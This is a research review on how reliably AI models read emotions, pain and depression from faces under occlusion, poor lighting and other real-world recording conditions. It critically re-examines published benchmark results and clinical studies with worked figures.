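CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions. One network turns the image into a list of numbers and another does the same for the text. Training pulls matching lists together and pushes the others apart. A developer can then classify a face without any expression labels by comparing its features v with the features t(c) of a sentence such as "a photo of a sad face" for each emotion c:

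p(c) = exp[cos(v, t(c)) / τ] / Σ exp[cos(v, t(k)) / τ]

Here cos measures how similar two lists are, and τ sets how strongly the best match dominates. Developers with labels usually train a small classifier on CLIP's features or retrain part of the network.

Web captions seldom describe facial expressions. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a dataset of 107,134 faces from films, with captions averaging 267 words. Each caption describes the overall expression, then individual features such as the brows and mouth. Learning these features separately might help a model when one of them is hidden. But Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the captions, so any expressions it mislabeled went into the training data.

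CLIP gives no consistent advantage on ordinary photographs. In the LaCoVL-FER comparison by Wang and colleagues, the seven methods that use CLIP score between 91.61% and 93.61% on RAF-DB, and the best method without it scores 92.57%. On AffectNet with eight classes, LaCoVL-FER is the only CLIP method that beats the best method without CLIP (64.75% against 64.40%), and it also uses an IR-50 backbone and landmarks.

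### Filling in the features of a covered face

Seo and Ko (2026), in *Text-Guided Feature Completion in the CLIP Embedding Space*, use CLIP to estimate what the covered part of a face would have contributed. Their system, TeCoRe, reconstructs features instead of pixels. A frozen CLIP network divides the picture into 576 patches and turns each into a list t of 1,024 numbers. A small network called the gate gives each patch a visibility score g, from 0 for covered to 1 for clear. A decoder then estimates replacement features R for every patch, using the visible patches and the text features of all the emotion classes. The system blends the two:

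z = g × t + (1 − g) × R

A patch of unobstructed cheek with g at 0.95 keeps 95% of its original features, while a patch of hand with g at 0.1 keeps only 10%. The classifier receives the average of the blended patches and CLIP's summary of the whole picture, which still includes the hand.

In training, the system processes each face twice, once clear and once with one or two rectangles covering 10% to 50% of the picture. For each covered patch, the decoder learns to reproduce the features CLIP gave the same patch in the clear picture. Another loss term pulls the whole-face features towards the text features of the correct emotion. The correct emotion is unknown when the system is in use, so the decoder always receives the descriptions of every class.

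The table compares TeCoRe with the best earlier method that Seo and Ko list for each test set. Accuracies are percentages, and TeCoRe's are averaged over three runs.

| Test faces | TeCoRe | Best earlier method listed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, covered | 91.42 | 88.15 (FG-AGR) | +3.27 |
| RAF-DB, turned 30° or more | 91.39 | 91.02 (FG-AGR) | +0.37 |
| RAF-DB, turned 45° or more | 91.10 | 90.50 (FG-AGR) | +0.60 |
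| FERPlus, covered | 84.79 | 85.95 (FERMixNet) | −1.16 |
| FERPlus, turned 30° or more | 88.46 | 88.55 (FERMixNet) | −0.09 |
| FERPlus, turned 45° or more | 88.05 | 87.57 (AMP-Net) | +0.48 |
| AffectNet, covered | 62.42 | 64.27 (AMP-Net) | −1.85 |
| AffectNet, turned 30° or more | 60.01 | 61.42 (MRAN) | −1.41 |
| AffectNet, turned 45° or more | 59.76 | 62.05 (MRAN) | −2.29 |

Seo and Ko claim that TeCoRe has the best result on both sets of turned FERPlus faces, but FERMixNet scores slightly higher at 30 degrees in their figures. Their comparison also leaves out LDR-Net, which scored more than a point above TeCoRe on the turned RAF-DB faces. LDR-Net's plain backbone scored about the same as TeCoRe on those faces. TeCoRe has a clear advantage only on the covered RAF-DB faces.

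### How much the text helps

Seo and Ko removed or replaced parts of the system and measured accuracy on the 734 covered RAF-DB faces:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP with a linear layer | 89.78 |
| Completion without text | 90.60 |
| Completion, text only as input to the decoder | 90.69 |
| Completion, text only as a training target | 91.33 |
| Completion, seven learned vectors in place of the text | 90.92 |
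| Full TeCoRe | 91.42 |
| Full TeCoRe without the gate | 90.19 |

Giving the decoder the text descriptions adds 0.09 points, a difference of less than one picture. Nearly all of the text's contribution comes from its use as a training target. The learned vectors contain no language, yet they keep 0.32 of the 0.82 points that the text adds. The remaining half a point is about four pictures, and it is smaller than the standard deviation of the full system's accuracy across its three runs, which was 0.62 points. So there is little evidence that the meaning of a word like "sad" helps to fill in a hidden mouth.

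The choice of CLIP network matters more. With a smaller CLIP network and smaller pictures, the linear layer scores 84.79%, five points lower than with the large version. Seo and Ko also retrained two older CLIP-based methods, CLIPER and CEPrompt, on the large network, where they reached 90.64% and 90.96%. TeCoRe's main advantage over them is that it trains about a tenth as many parameters. Running it takes about 185 billion operations per picture, compared with 1.8 billion for a ResNet-18.

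Seo and Ko also sorted the 734 pictures by what covers the face. Glasses account for 193, hands for 101, and masks or cloth for only five. The eyes or forehead are covered in 395 pictures and the mouth or chin in 148. On those 148, TeCoRe classifies one more picture correctly than the linear layer. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles surgical masks. On 39 faces cut off by the edge of the picture, TeCoRe scores 83.76% and the linear layer 89.74%, probably because TeCoRe's training rectangles never imitated a missing part of the frame. All three runs misclassified the same 41 faces, labelling 21 of them neutral.

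### Learning from unlabelled face video

A network can learn from video without emotion labels by filling in hidden patches. MAE-DFER and HiCMAE learned this way from VoxCeleb2, a collection of YouTube videos of people talking, before training on labelled expression clips. The hidden patches resemble a hand over the face, so this pretraining might protect against occlusion. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) tested both models, but only on ordinary clips.

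*Learning All-in-One Face Analysis Model from Unlabeled Videos* (Sha, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes AIO-Face, a model trained on about five million VoxCeleb frames. One network extracts what stays the same through a video, such as the person's identity, and another extracts what changes from frame to frame, such as expression and head angle. A third network uses both sets of features to rebuild the video, and also to make videos that combine one person's identity with another's movements. Training requires the first two networks to recover the same features from these new videos.

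Sha and colleagues trained a small classifier on the changing features to detect action units in DISFA, a set of laboratory videos. Its average F1 was 0.462, compared with 0.450 for the next best model without labelled pretraining in their comparison and 0.560 for JAA-Net, which learned from labels and landmarks.

Sha and colleagues test difficult poses only for identity recognition and report no action-unit results specifically for covered, dark or turned faces. AIO-Face correctly classified whether two photographs showed the same person 76.57% of the time on ordinary pairs and 63.05% on pairs taken from different angles, where guessing would score 50%. ArcFace scored 92.08% on the second set. Like expressions, a passing hand or a flickering lamp changes from frame to frame, and nothing in the training keeps such changes out of the features used for expression.

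### Asking a model what the face shows

A user can show a vision-language model a video and ask which emotion the face expresses, without a separate expression classifier. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight such models on DFEW and on MAFW, a set of about 10,000 clips with eleven emotion classes. They used equal numbers of test clips per class and repeated each test with the frames in random order. The table gives macro F1 for some of the models.

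| Model | DFEW | DFEW, frames shuffled | MAFW | MAFW, frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCMAE (specialised) | 0.573 | 0.480 | 0.399 | 0.335 |
| MAE-DFER (specialised) | 0.565 | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.376 | 0.363 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.274 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.245 | 0.251 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that vision-language models perform worse than the specialised ones. This held for every open model they tested, but Gemini scored highest on DFEW without any training on its clips.

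Shuffling the frames lowered the specialised models' DFEW scores by about 15% and barely affected the others. This matters for robustness because a model that ignores frame order can't distinguish the steady movement of a smile from jitter in the crop.

More frames didn't reliably help either. When Agarwal and colleagues raised the sampling rate for two open models from one frame a second to 25, scores improved up to about five frames a second and then fell, eventually below where they started. The researchers attribute the drop to near-identical frames crowding out the few that matter. They then had the model describe the movement between widely spaced frames in words before classifying the frames and descriptions together, which raised F1 by 0.010 to 0.028 on the three models they tried. In a shaky video, though, the descriptions could include movement that the face never made.

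The other cause they tested is a bias towards common emotions. Gemini's F1 on MAFW was 0.60 for happiness but 0.09 for helplessness. Across the eleven emotions, its scores rose with how often the English word appears in Google's collection of scanned books (correlation 0.79). Word counts are an indirect measure of the training data, and helplessness may also be harder to see on a face. Further training of Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 clips, with equal numbers per emotion, gives stronger evidence, as it spread the model's answers more evenly and improved results on the rare classes.

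### Errors that some annotators share

Some of a model's wrong answers may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous face. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, November 2026) checked this on 11,697 DFEW clips, each labelled by ten people. Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (12 billion) received 16 evenly spaced frames per clip and no sound. For clips on which the annotators disagreed, the paper counted how many wrong answers matched a minority vote.

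A model that often confuses sad with neutral will match some minority votes by chance. To estimate how many, Pandey and colleagues shuffled each model's wrong answers among clips with the same majority label and level of agreement. All figures are percentages.

| Model | WAR | UAR | Errors matching a minority vote | Same, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, no training on DFEW | 46.64 | 38.99 | 64.33 | 50.78 |
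| Qwen3-VL, no training on DFEW | 58.13 | 52.16 | 61.69 | 43.13 |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on DFEW | 75.40 | 65.68 | 69.45 | 41.48 |

After fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL scored slightly above MAE-DFER's published 74.43% WAR and slightly below S4D's 76.68%; both are specialised models. Across all clips, the fine-tuned model chose the majority label 75.4% of the time, a minority label 15.7% of the time and a label no annotator chose 8.9% of the time. Its errors matched a minority label more often than chance, even on clips where nine of the ten annotators agreed (45% against 26%). On MAFW, with no further training, 29.7% of Qwen3-VL's errors matched another accepted label, compared with 14.8% after shuffling.

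These matches don't show that the model is robust, because Pandey and colleagues didn't separate the effects of light, head angle and visibility. If dim lighting makes a relaxed face look sad to four annotators and to the model, their shared reading is still an error. Even when the annotators and the model agree, the person may have felt something else.

### What the written answer leaves out

Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, showed in October 2026 that a model's score also depends on how researchers read its answer. Tobias Hallmen also led the tests on children's faces. The new study uses 2,500 computer-generated portraits, for which four psychologists rated 40 emotions from 0 to 7. The measure of agreement is

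κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)

where O(i, j) is how often one rater gives i and the other j, and E(i, j) is how often that would happen by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0.

Models usually write out their ratings, and a program extracts them. Hallmen and colleagues instead asked "Does this face express X?" for each emotion, recorded the probability the model gave to "yes", and converted it to the 0–7 scale using the experts' ratings of other portraits. On the five emotions with the most expert agreement, eleven open models averaged 0.425 from written ratings and 0.553 from probabilities. By comparison, two experts agreed at 0.468, and the average of three experts agreed with the fourth at 0.563. Only one model was significantly better than 0.563.

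About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the other half from using the probability of "yes". For one smiling portrait, Gemma 4's written list left out elation, which three of the four experts had marked. Its probability of "yes" for elation was only 1.1%, but that was higher than for 84% of the other portraits.

The benefit was much smaller on photographs of real people posing six expressions, where accuracy rose by three points on average and fell for two of the eleven models. Hallmen and colleagues didn't test unconstrained recordings. Their method could still make robustness tests more sensitive. If dim light lowers the probability of "happy" from 0.95 to 0.55, the written answer may stay the same, so the flip rate would be zero even though the model is now close to changing its answer.

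### Current models on damaged faces

The most direct test of current vision-language models is MIME, a November 2026 benchmark from *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew its 2,000 clips from social media and four existing datasets, and degraded the face, the sound or both in most of them. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four of the seven models tested in classifying seven emotions.

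| Model | Complete clips | Facial detail missing | Face structure missing | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 51.13 | 48.73 | 48.13 | 41.50 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 48.12 | 44.94 | 40.25 | 42.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.10 | 50.96 | 49.38 | 44.25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.07 | 24.68 | 36.93 | 50.00 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models lose a lot of accuracy when facial detail is missing. Their figures don't support this, since Gemini did better on those clips than on complete ones and GPT-5 mini did best with no picture. The likely reason is that each condition uses different clips, and some sets may be easier than others. All seven models scored poorly, but the benchmark can't show how much of that is due to missing facial detail.

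Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, damaged the same pictures they had tested clean, which avoids this problem. They applied eleven kinds of damage, including a covered centre and changed brightness, to the FERPlus test set. Their model combines five copies of DINOv2, each fine-tuned separately on expressions, and is 85.7% accurate on clean pictures. The aim was to detect unfamiliar pictures from disagreement among the copies:

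disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. If every copy gives 50% happy and 50% neutral, the disagreement is zero and the face is probably ambiguous. If some copies give 100% happy and others 100% neutral, the disagreement is high and the picture is probably unlike the training data. At the strongest level of damage, disagreement was higher for the damaged picture than for a clean one in about 70% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. A warning based on disagreement would therefore miss many bad frames.

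Comparable tests of the largest commercial models on covered, dark or badly cropped faces are hard to find. Accuracy on ordinary clips is a poor guide to robustness among models with similar scores, and a model that receives the full frame may rely on the setting. Researchers could test robustness without new recordings by giving a model the same 16 frames from each DFEW clip twice, once unaltered and once darkened, shifted or partly covered, and comparing the probability of each emotion.

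## How reliable are readings of pain and other distress in everyday recordings?

Models cannot reliably detect pain or depression from an ordinary phone video of someone who was not in their training data. Ordun, Cha and colleagues (2022), in *Intelligent Sight and Sound*, trained a network on videos that cancer patients had made of themselves, mostly at home. Using the face alone, it distinguished patients with pain from those without it with 56.8% accuracy. Always answering "pain" would have been 55.2% accurate. Dark rooms, masks and lowered heads cause some of the errors, but even a perfect recording may not show how much pain a person is in.

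### Why distress is harder to read than a posed expression

Rana, Latif and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Screening for Distress*, distinguish ordinary emotions such as fear or sadness, which pass, from distress, which persists and wears down a person's ability to cope. In research they review, depressed people looked down more, smiled more briefly and less intensely, and made longer self-touching gestures. Software that discards frames as bad recordings when the head is lowered or a hand is on the face therefore also discards evidence of distress.

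Sudden pain is easier to see. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology* lists the action units that researchers link to it: lowered brows (AU4), tightening around the eyes (AU6 and AU7), a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip (AU9 and AU10) and closed eyes (AU43). The Prkachin-Solomon index combines their intensities into a score from 0 to 16:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

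AU43 is scored 0 or 1, and the other action units are scored from 0 to 5. Someone whose face stays still gets a pain score close to zero, whatever the lighting. Ordun and colleagues cite a 1995 study of 43 lung cancer outpatients, filmed at home, whose faces were subdued and showed few grimaces. Some patients also hide pain because they believe that "good patients" don't complain.

The labels usually come from self-report and often cover weeks, while the video may last half a minute.

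### Cancer patients filming themselves

The US National Cancer Institute ran the trial behind *Intelligent Sight and Sound*. Its first dataset has 509 videos from 29 adults in treatment, who enrolled between December 2020 and July 2021. Patients were asked to check in three times a week for three months. Each time, they answered nine questions about their pain and how it interfered with their lives, read a short neutral passage aloud, and filmed their answer to "Please describe how you feel right now." Ordun and colleagues analysed the videos of these answers.

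The instructions told patients to sit alone in a quiet, brightly lit room, preferably in front of a white wall. The app showed them a blurred live picture, so they could centre their faces without adjusting their expressions. Many recordings still had problems. Some patients sat in front of a door with signs on it, in glaring sunshine or in rooms so dark the picture was grainy, and some wore masks. The researchers couldn't open the videos of a thirtieth patient.

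Each patient had one label, the worst pain they remembered from the 30 days before joining, on a scale from 0 to 10. A patient who had severe pain in that month but none on the day of filming is still labelled "severe" in every frame. The dataset's 189,999 frames therefore contain only 29 independent labels, and two patients supplied 40% of the frames.

Ordun and colleagues tested each patient with a model that had not been trained on that patient, then averaged the accuracy across patients. The first row below is calculated from the 16 patients with pain and the 13 without. The questionnaire rows also include sex, skin type and time of day. All figures are percentages.

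| Input | All patients | Patients without pain | Patients with pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always answers "pain") | 55.2 | 0 | 100 |
| Face | 56.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Landmarks | 37.3 | 47.9 | 28.7 |
| Face and landmarks | 51.3 | 30.4 | 68.3 |
| Sound | 45.6 | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Questionnaire | 65.0 | 70.6 | 60.2 |
| Face, landmarks and questionnaire | 65.7 | 58.2 | 71.7 |

With four levels of pain instead of two, the face model scored 37.8%, while always answering "none" would have scored 44.8%. The best combination scored 0.7 points higher than the questionnaire alone, a difference of about a fifth of one patient. A clinic that already asks patients about their pain would gain almost nothing from the camera.

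One patient with severe pain never filled in the questionnaire, so the researchers entered zeros for all nine answers. The questionnaire model was wrong on nearly all of that patient's data, presumably because zeros look like a report of no pain.

Ordun and colleagues compare their results with a hit rate of up to 82.4% on videos of people moving an injured shoulder. Trained observers derived the pain scores for those videos from the people's faces, which makes the task much easier for a model that also relies on faces.

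### Frames without a face

The face detector found a face in 173,011 of the 189,999 frames, and the landmark program succeeded on 168,063 of those. Together, the two steps lost 11.5% of the frames, although the patients were cooperating and facing the camera.

The lost frames were spread very unevenly across patients. Ordun and colleagues publish frame counts for each patient and face counts for each of their ten test groups. The differences between these counts show that two groups, with six patients between them, account for 16,798 of the 16,988 frames without a face. The other 23 patients lost 190 of about 88,000 frames, or 0.2%. In one of the two groups, the detector found no face in 13,982 of 83,575 frames. The patient with the fewest frames in that group had 6,953 in total, so at least half of the missing ones came from the other two patients.

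The published figures don't give the cause. They also can't show whether pain made a face harder to find, because one of those two patients had severe pain and the other had none.

### How lost frames bias a score

Frames that vanish at random make a score less precise but don't push it up or down. Frames that vanish because of the person's state do. If p is the true share of frames that show distress, and the software keeps a share a of those frames and a share b of the calm ones, the share of distress among the frames that remain is

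q = p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·b]

Suppose a patient makes two recordings of 1,000 frames each, and the model correctly classifies every frame it receives. In the second recording, the patient feels worse and lowers their head more often.

| | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Frames that show distress | 200 | 300 |
| Of these, frames in which the software finds the face | 100 | 75 |
| Calm frames in which the software finds the face | 784 | 686 |
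| Measured share of distress | 11.3% | 9.9% |
| Frames lost | 11.6% | 23.9% |

The patient's distress rose by half, but the measured score fell. The loss on the first visit is about the same as in the cancer trial, so a total loss of that size can hide a large bias. Giving clear frames more weight would increase the error, for the same reason as when a hand covers a laugh.

The last row is a reason for caution. An app could show the share of lost frames beside the score, or report a range. On the first visit, the true share of distress frames would be 10.0% if every lost frame had been calm and 21.6% if every one had shown distress. On the second visit, the range is 7.5% to 31.4%, which is too wide to support the claim that the patient has improved.

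### Later results from the trial

The trial then recorded patients in the clinic with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, both less than two feet away. *A Generative Approach for Image Registration of Visible-Thermal (VT) Cancer Faces* (Ordun, Cha and colleagues, 2023) describes 29,461 pairs of images from 44 patients. Older patients tended to look down while they spoke, even with the cameras directly in front of them. The two cameras recorded the face from different angles, so the team trained a network to align the thermal image with the ordinary one. The network did less well on badly warped faces that were also covered by a mask, or by glasses and a hat. The paper measures image quality and doesn't predict pain.

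A copy of the trial's registry record, *Machine Learning to Analyze Facial Imaging, Voice and Spoken Language*, lists the trial as completed in March 2024 with 83 of the planned 112 participants. Pain predictions for the full group don't appear to be public, so the results from the first 29 patients remain the best guide to how well the approach works.

### Depression and the phone camera

In *FacePsy*, Islam and Bae (2024) tested an Android app designed to look for signs of depression during ordinary phone use. It turns on the front camera for ten seconds when the user unlocks the phone or opens one of 35 chosen apps. From each picture it extracts 12 action units, the probability of a smile, how open the eyes are, the angle of the head and 133 landmarks. It then deletes the picture, so no images of the face leave the phone.

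Twenty-five of the 38 people who joined completed the four weeks. They filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, at the start, middle and end. Islam and Bae counted a two-week period as depressive if the score was at least 5, the threshold for mild symptoms, at both the start and end of the period. By this definition, 14 periods were depressive and 30 were not.

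| Test | Accuracy | Area under the curve | Average error in PHQ-9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a person the model had not trained on | 51% | 67% | 3.26 |
| On a new day from people it had trained on | 69% | 81% | 3.08 |

The second test is much easier than it looks. A person's label stays the same for two weeks, so a model that recognises the person can reuse the label from another day without detecting anything about their mood. Islam and Bae argue that their features don't depend on identity, but the positions of 133 points on a face also reflect its shape, and people hold their phones at habitual angles. The 81% might apply to a user who has already completed several questionnaires, but the first row is the relevant one for a new user.

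Always answering "not depressed" would be right for 30 of the 44 periods, or 68%, although the accuracies in the table may count days instead of periods. The first model still ranked people better than chance, so some of its errors probably come from a cut-off that doesn't work well for new people.

Missing data may have depended on mood here as well. Islam and Bae left out six further periods, all of which they describe as depressive, because participants had stopped complying. They may be using the word loosely, but if they mean it literally, the study lost 30% of its depressive periods and none of the others. The app also records only when people use their phones, so people who withdraw from friends and apps as they get worse supply less data.

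Islam and Bae list a larger phone study, MoodCapture, of 177 people over 90 days. Its model reached a balanced accuracy of 61% on people it had not trained on, where guessing gives 50%. Two independent studies have therefore found that the signal for a new user is weak.

A phone-based successor from 2025 or 2026 is hard to find. *Expresso-AI* (Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues, 2026) estimates depression severity from video, but it uses a 2014 benchmark of 150 people reading aloud and answering questions on camera. It skips frames in which the face detector's confidence is below 0.75 and joins the remaining crops into a video. If confidence stays below that level while a person looks down for two seconds, the model receives a video with those two seconds cut out.

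### Landmarks on the faces of people with dementia

People with advanced dementia often can't describe their pain, so a camera that detected it would be especially useful to them. Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, tested whether programs that locate facial landmarks work on their faces. They used recordings of 86 older adults, 42 with dementia and 44 without, lying on a bed and then moving with a physiotherapist's help to locate painful areas. The researchers marked the landmarks by hand on about eight frontal images per person, covering different levels of pain.

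A program succeeded on an image if its average landmark error was below 5% of the face's diagonal. All seven programs succeeded less often on people with dementia, by 8.5 to 21.5 percentage points. The gap was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose, where most signs of pain appear, than along the jaw. The team then retrained four programs on these recordings, each time leaving out the person used for testing. The table gives success rates in percent.

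| Program | Before: without dementia | Before: with dementia | Gap | After: without dementia | After: with dementia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLNF | 71.9 | 63.4 | 8.5 | 87.8 | 75.9 | 11.9 |
| CFSS | 80.1 | 65.8 | 14.3 | 56.5 | 36.9 | 19.6 |
| AAM | 87.8 | 71.7 | 16.1 | 94.3 | 83.9 | 10.4 |
| FAN | 81.5 | 61.9 | 19.6 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 5.8 |

In Asgarian and colleagues' tests, retraining narrowed the gap between people with and without dementia for AAM and FAN but widened it for the other two programs, though they conclude that retraining can't reduce the gap. For FAN, the gap fell by more than two thirds, but the program still failed more than twice as often on people with dementia (9.8% against 4.0%).

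Both groups were old, so age alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although age does add errors. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) reports that on one photograph collection, the odds of an error on a damaged image were 31% higher for the oldest people than for the youngest.

The gap could be wider in daily care than in these figures. Asgarian and colleagues used high-quality images, turned tilted faces upright by hand and gave every program the same face box, so their test left out several steps that can fail. On faces in profile, no program succeeded on more than 45% of either group. However, the study did not measure pain predictions, and in Belmonte and colleagues' tests, landmark accuracy was a poor guide to expression accuracy.

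### Newborns behind tubes and tape

Newborns can't report pain either, and in hospital, feeding tubes, the fixings of breathing tubes or the goggles worn during light treatment for jaundice often cover part of their faces. *InfantFace* (Bin-Obaid, Cobo and colleagues, 2026) compared face detectors on 1,026 video frames of 57 hospitalized newborns, using average precision, which is 1 when a detector finds every face without false alarms. MTCNN, the detector from the cancer trial, scored 0.98 on web photographs and 0.54 on the newborns.

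Their own detector, trained on millions of ordinary faces, scored 0.87 on the newborns. Further training on frames of 56 other newborns raised the score to 0.96. That result comes from one research collection, and an earlier detector they discuss fell from 99% accuracy to 62.7% on 14 new infants.

A program can find a face and still fail to place landmarks on it accurately. In a companion paper, *NeoLoc-68*, Bin-Obaid, Cobo and colleagues (2026) trained a program to place 68 landmarks on newborns' faces, mostly in frames from a heel prick for a blood test. It missed 5.3% of the faces before training on newborns and 1.77% afterwards, but its landmarks still failed on 22.3%. The team had also removed seven of the original 1,130 frames because hands or equipment covered the face completely. On a ward, such frames can't be removed in advance. The researchers mention that sudden movements in pain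 blur the picture, so the worst frames again come at the moments that matter most.

Some high accuracy scores for detecting newborn pain leave out these failures. *On AI Approaches for Promoting Maternal and Neonatal Health* describes a system that classified pain in ten newborns with 94% to 96% accuracy. Its developers had placed the facial landmarks manually because a hand or pacifier often blocked the view. *Neonatal Face and Facial Landmark Detection from Video Recordings* (2023) notes that researchers commonly select newborns' faces manually because detectors perform so poorly.

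Medical devices can cover part of the face in adults in intensive care, and sedation and swelling weaken their facial movements. *Deep Learning-Based Pain Classifier Based on the Facial Expression* describes a classifier that concentrates on the area around the eyebrows, which devices usually leave visible. The classifier detected grimacing with about 90% accuracy, and tense or grimacing faces with about 80%. These figures measure how well it recognizes expressions, so they don't show how often it would detect pain in a patient too sedated to grimace.

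A covered face and a still face can both lower the Prkachin-Solomon pain score, but a better recording helps only when the face is covered. Suppose a patient in pain has AU4, AU7 and AU10 at 3 and closed eyes, for a score of 10. If tape hides the nose and upper lip and the software scores the hidden movements as zero, the total drops to 7. Removing the tape, or leaving out the nose and lip term and rescaling the rest, would correct most of the error. If sedation keeps the same patient's face almost still, the score might be 1 even with the whole face in view.

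### Bad recording or missing signal?

In the cancer trial, the face model was almost always wrong on five patients. Lost frames can't explain four of those failures, because the detector found nearly every face in those patients' test groups, with 0 to 19 frames missing per group. Glare or darkness in the remaining frames could still explain them, as could labels recorded weeks earlier.

Two comparisons would separate these causes. The first would record the same patient both in good light and in the conditions they have at home, to isolate the errors that come from the recording.

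The second test is to compare patients with themselves. The trial asked patients to rate their current pain at every check-in, but the published models predict only the fixed label from enrolment. A model that detected pain should give higher scores on days when the same patient reported more pain. Recognising the patient wouldn't help, because the patient is the same each time. The test would also be fairer to people with placid faces, since a small change from their usual expression could count even if a stranger wouldn't notice it.
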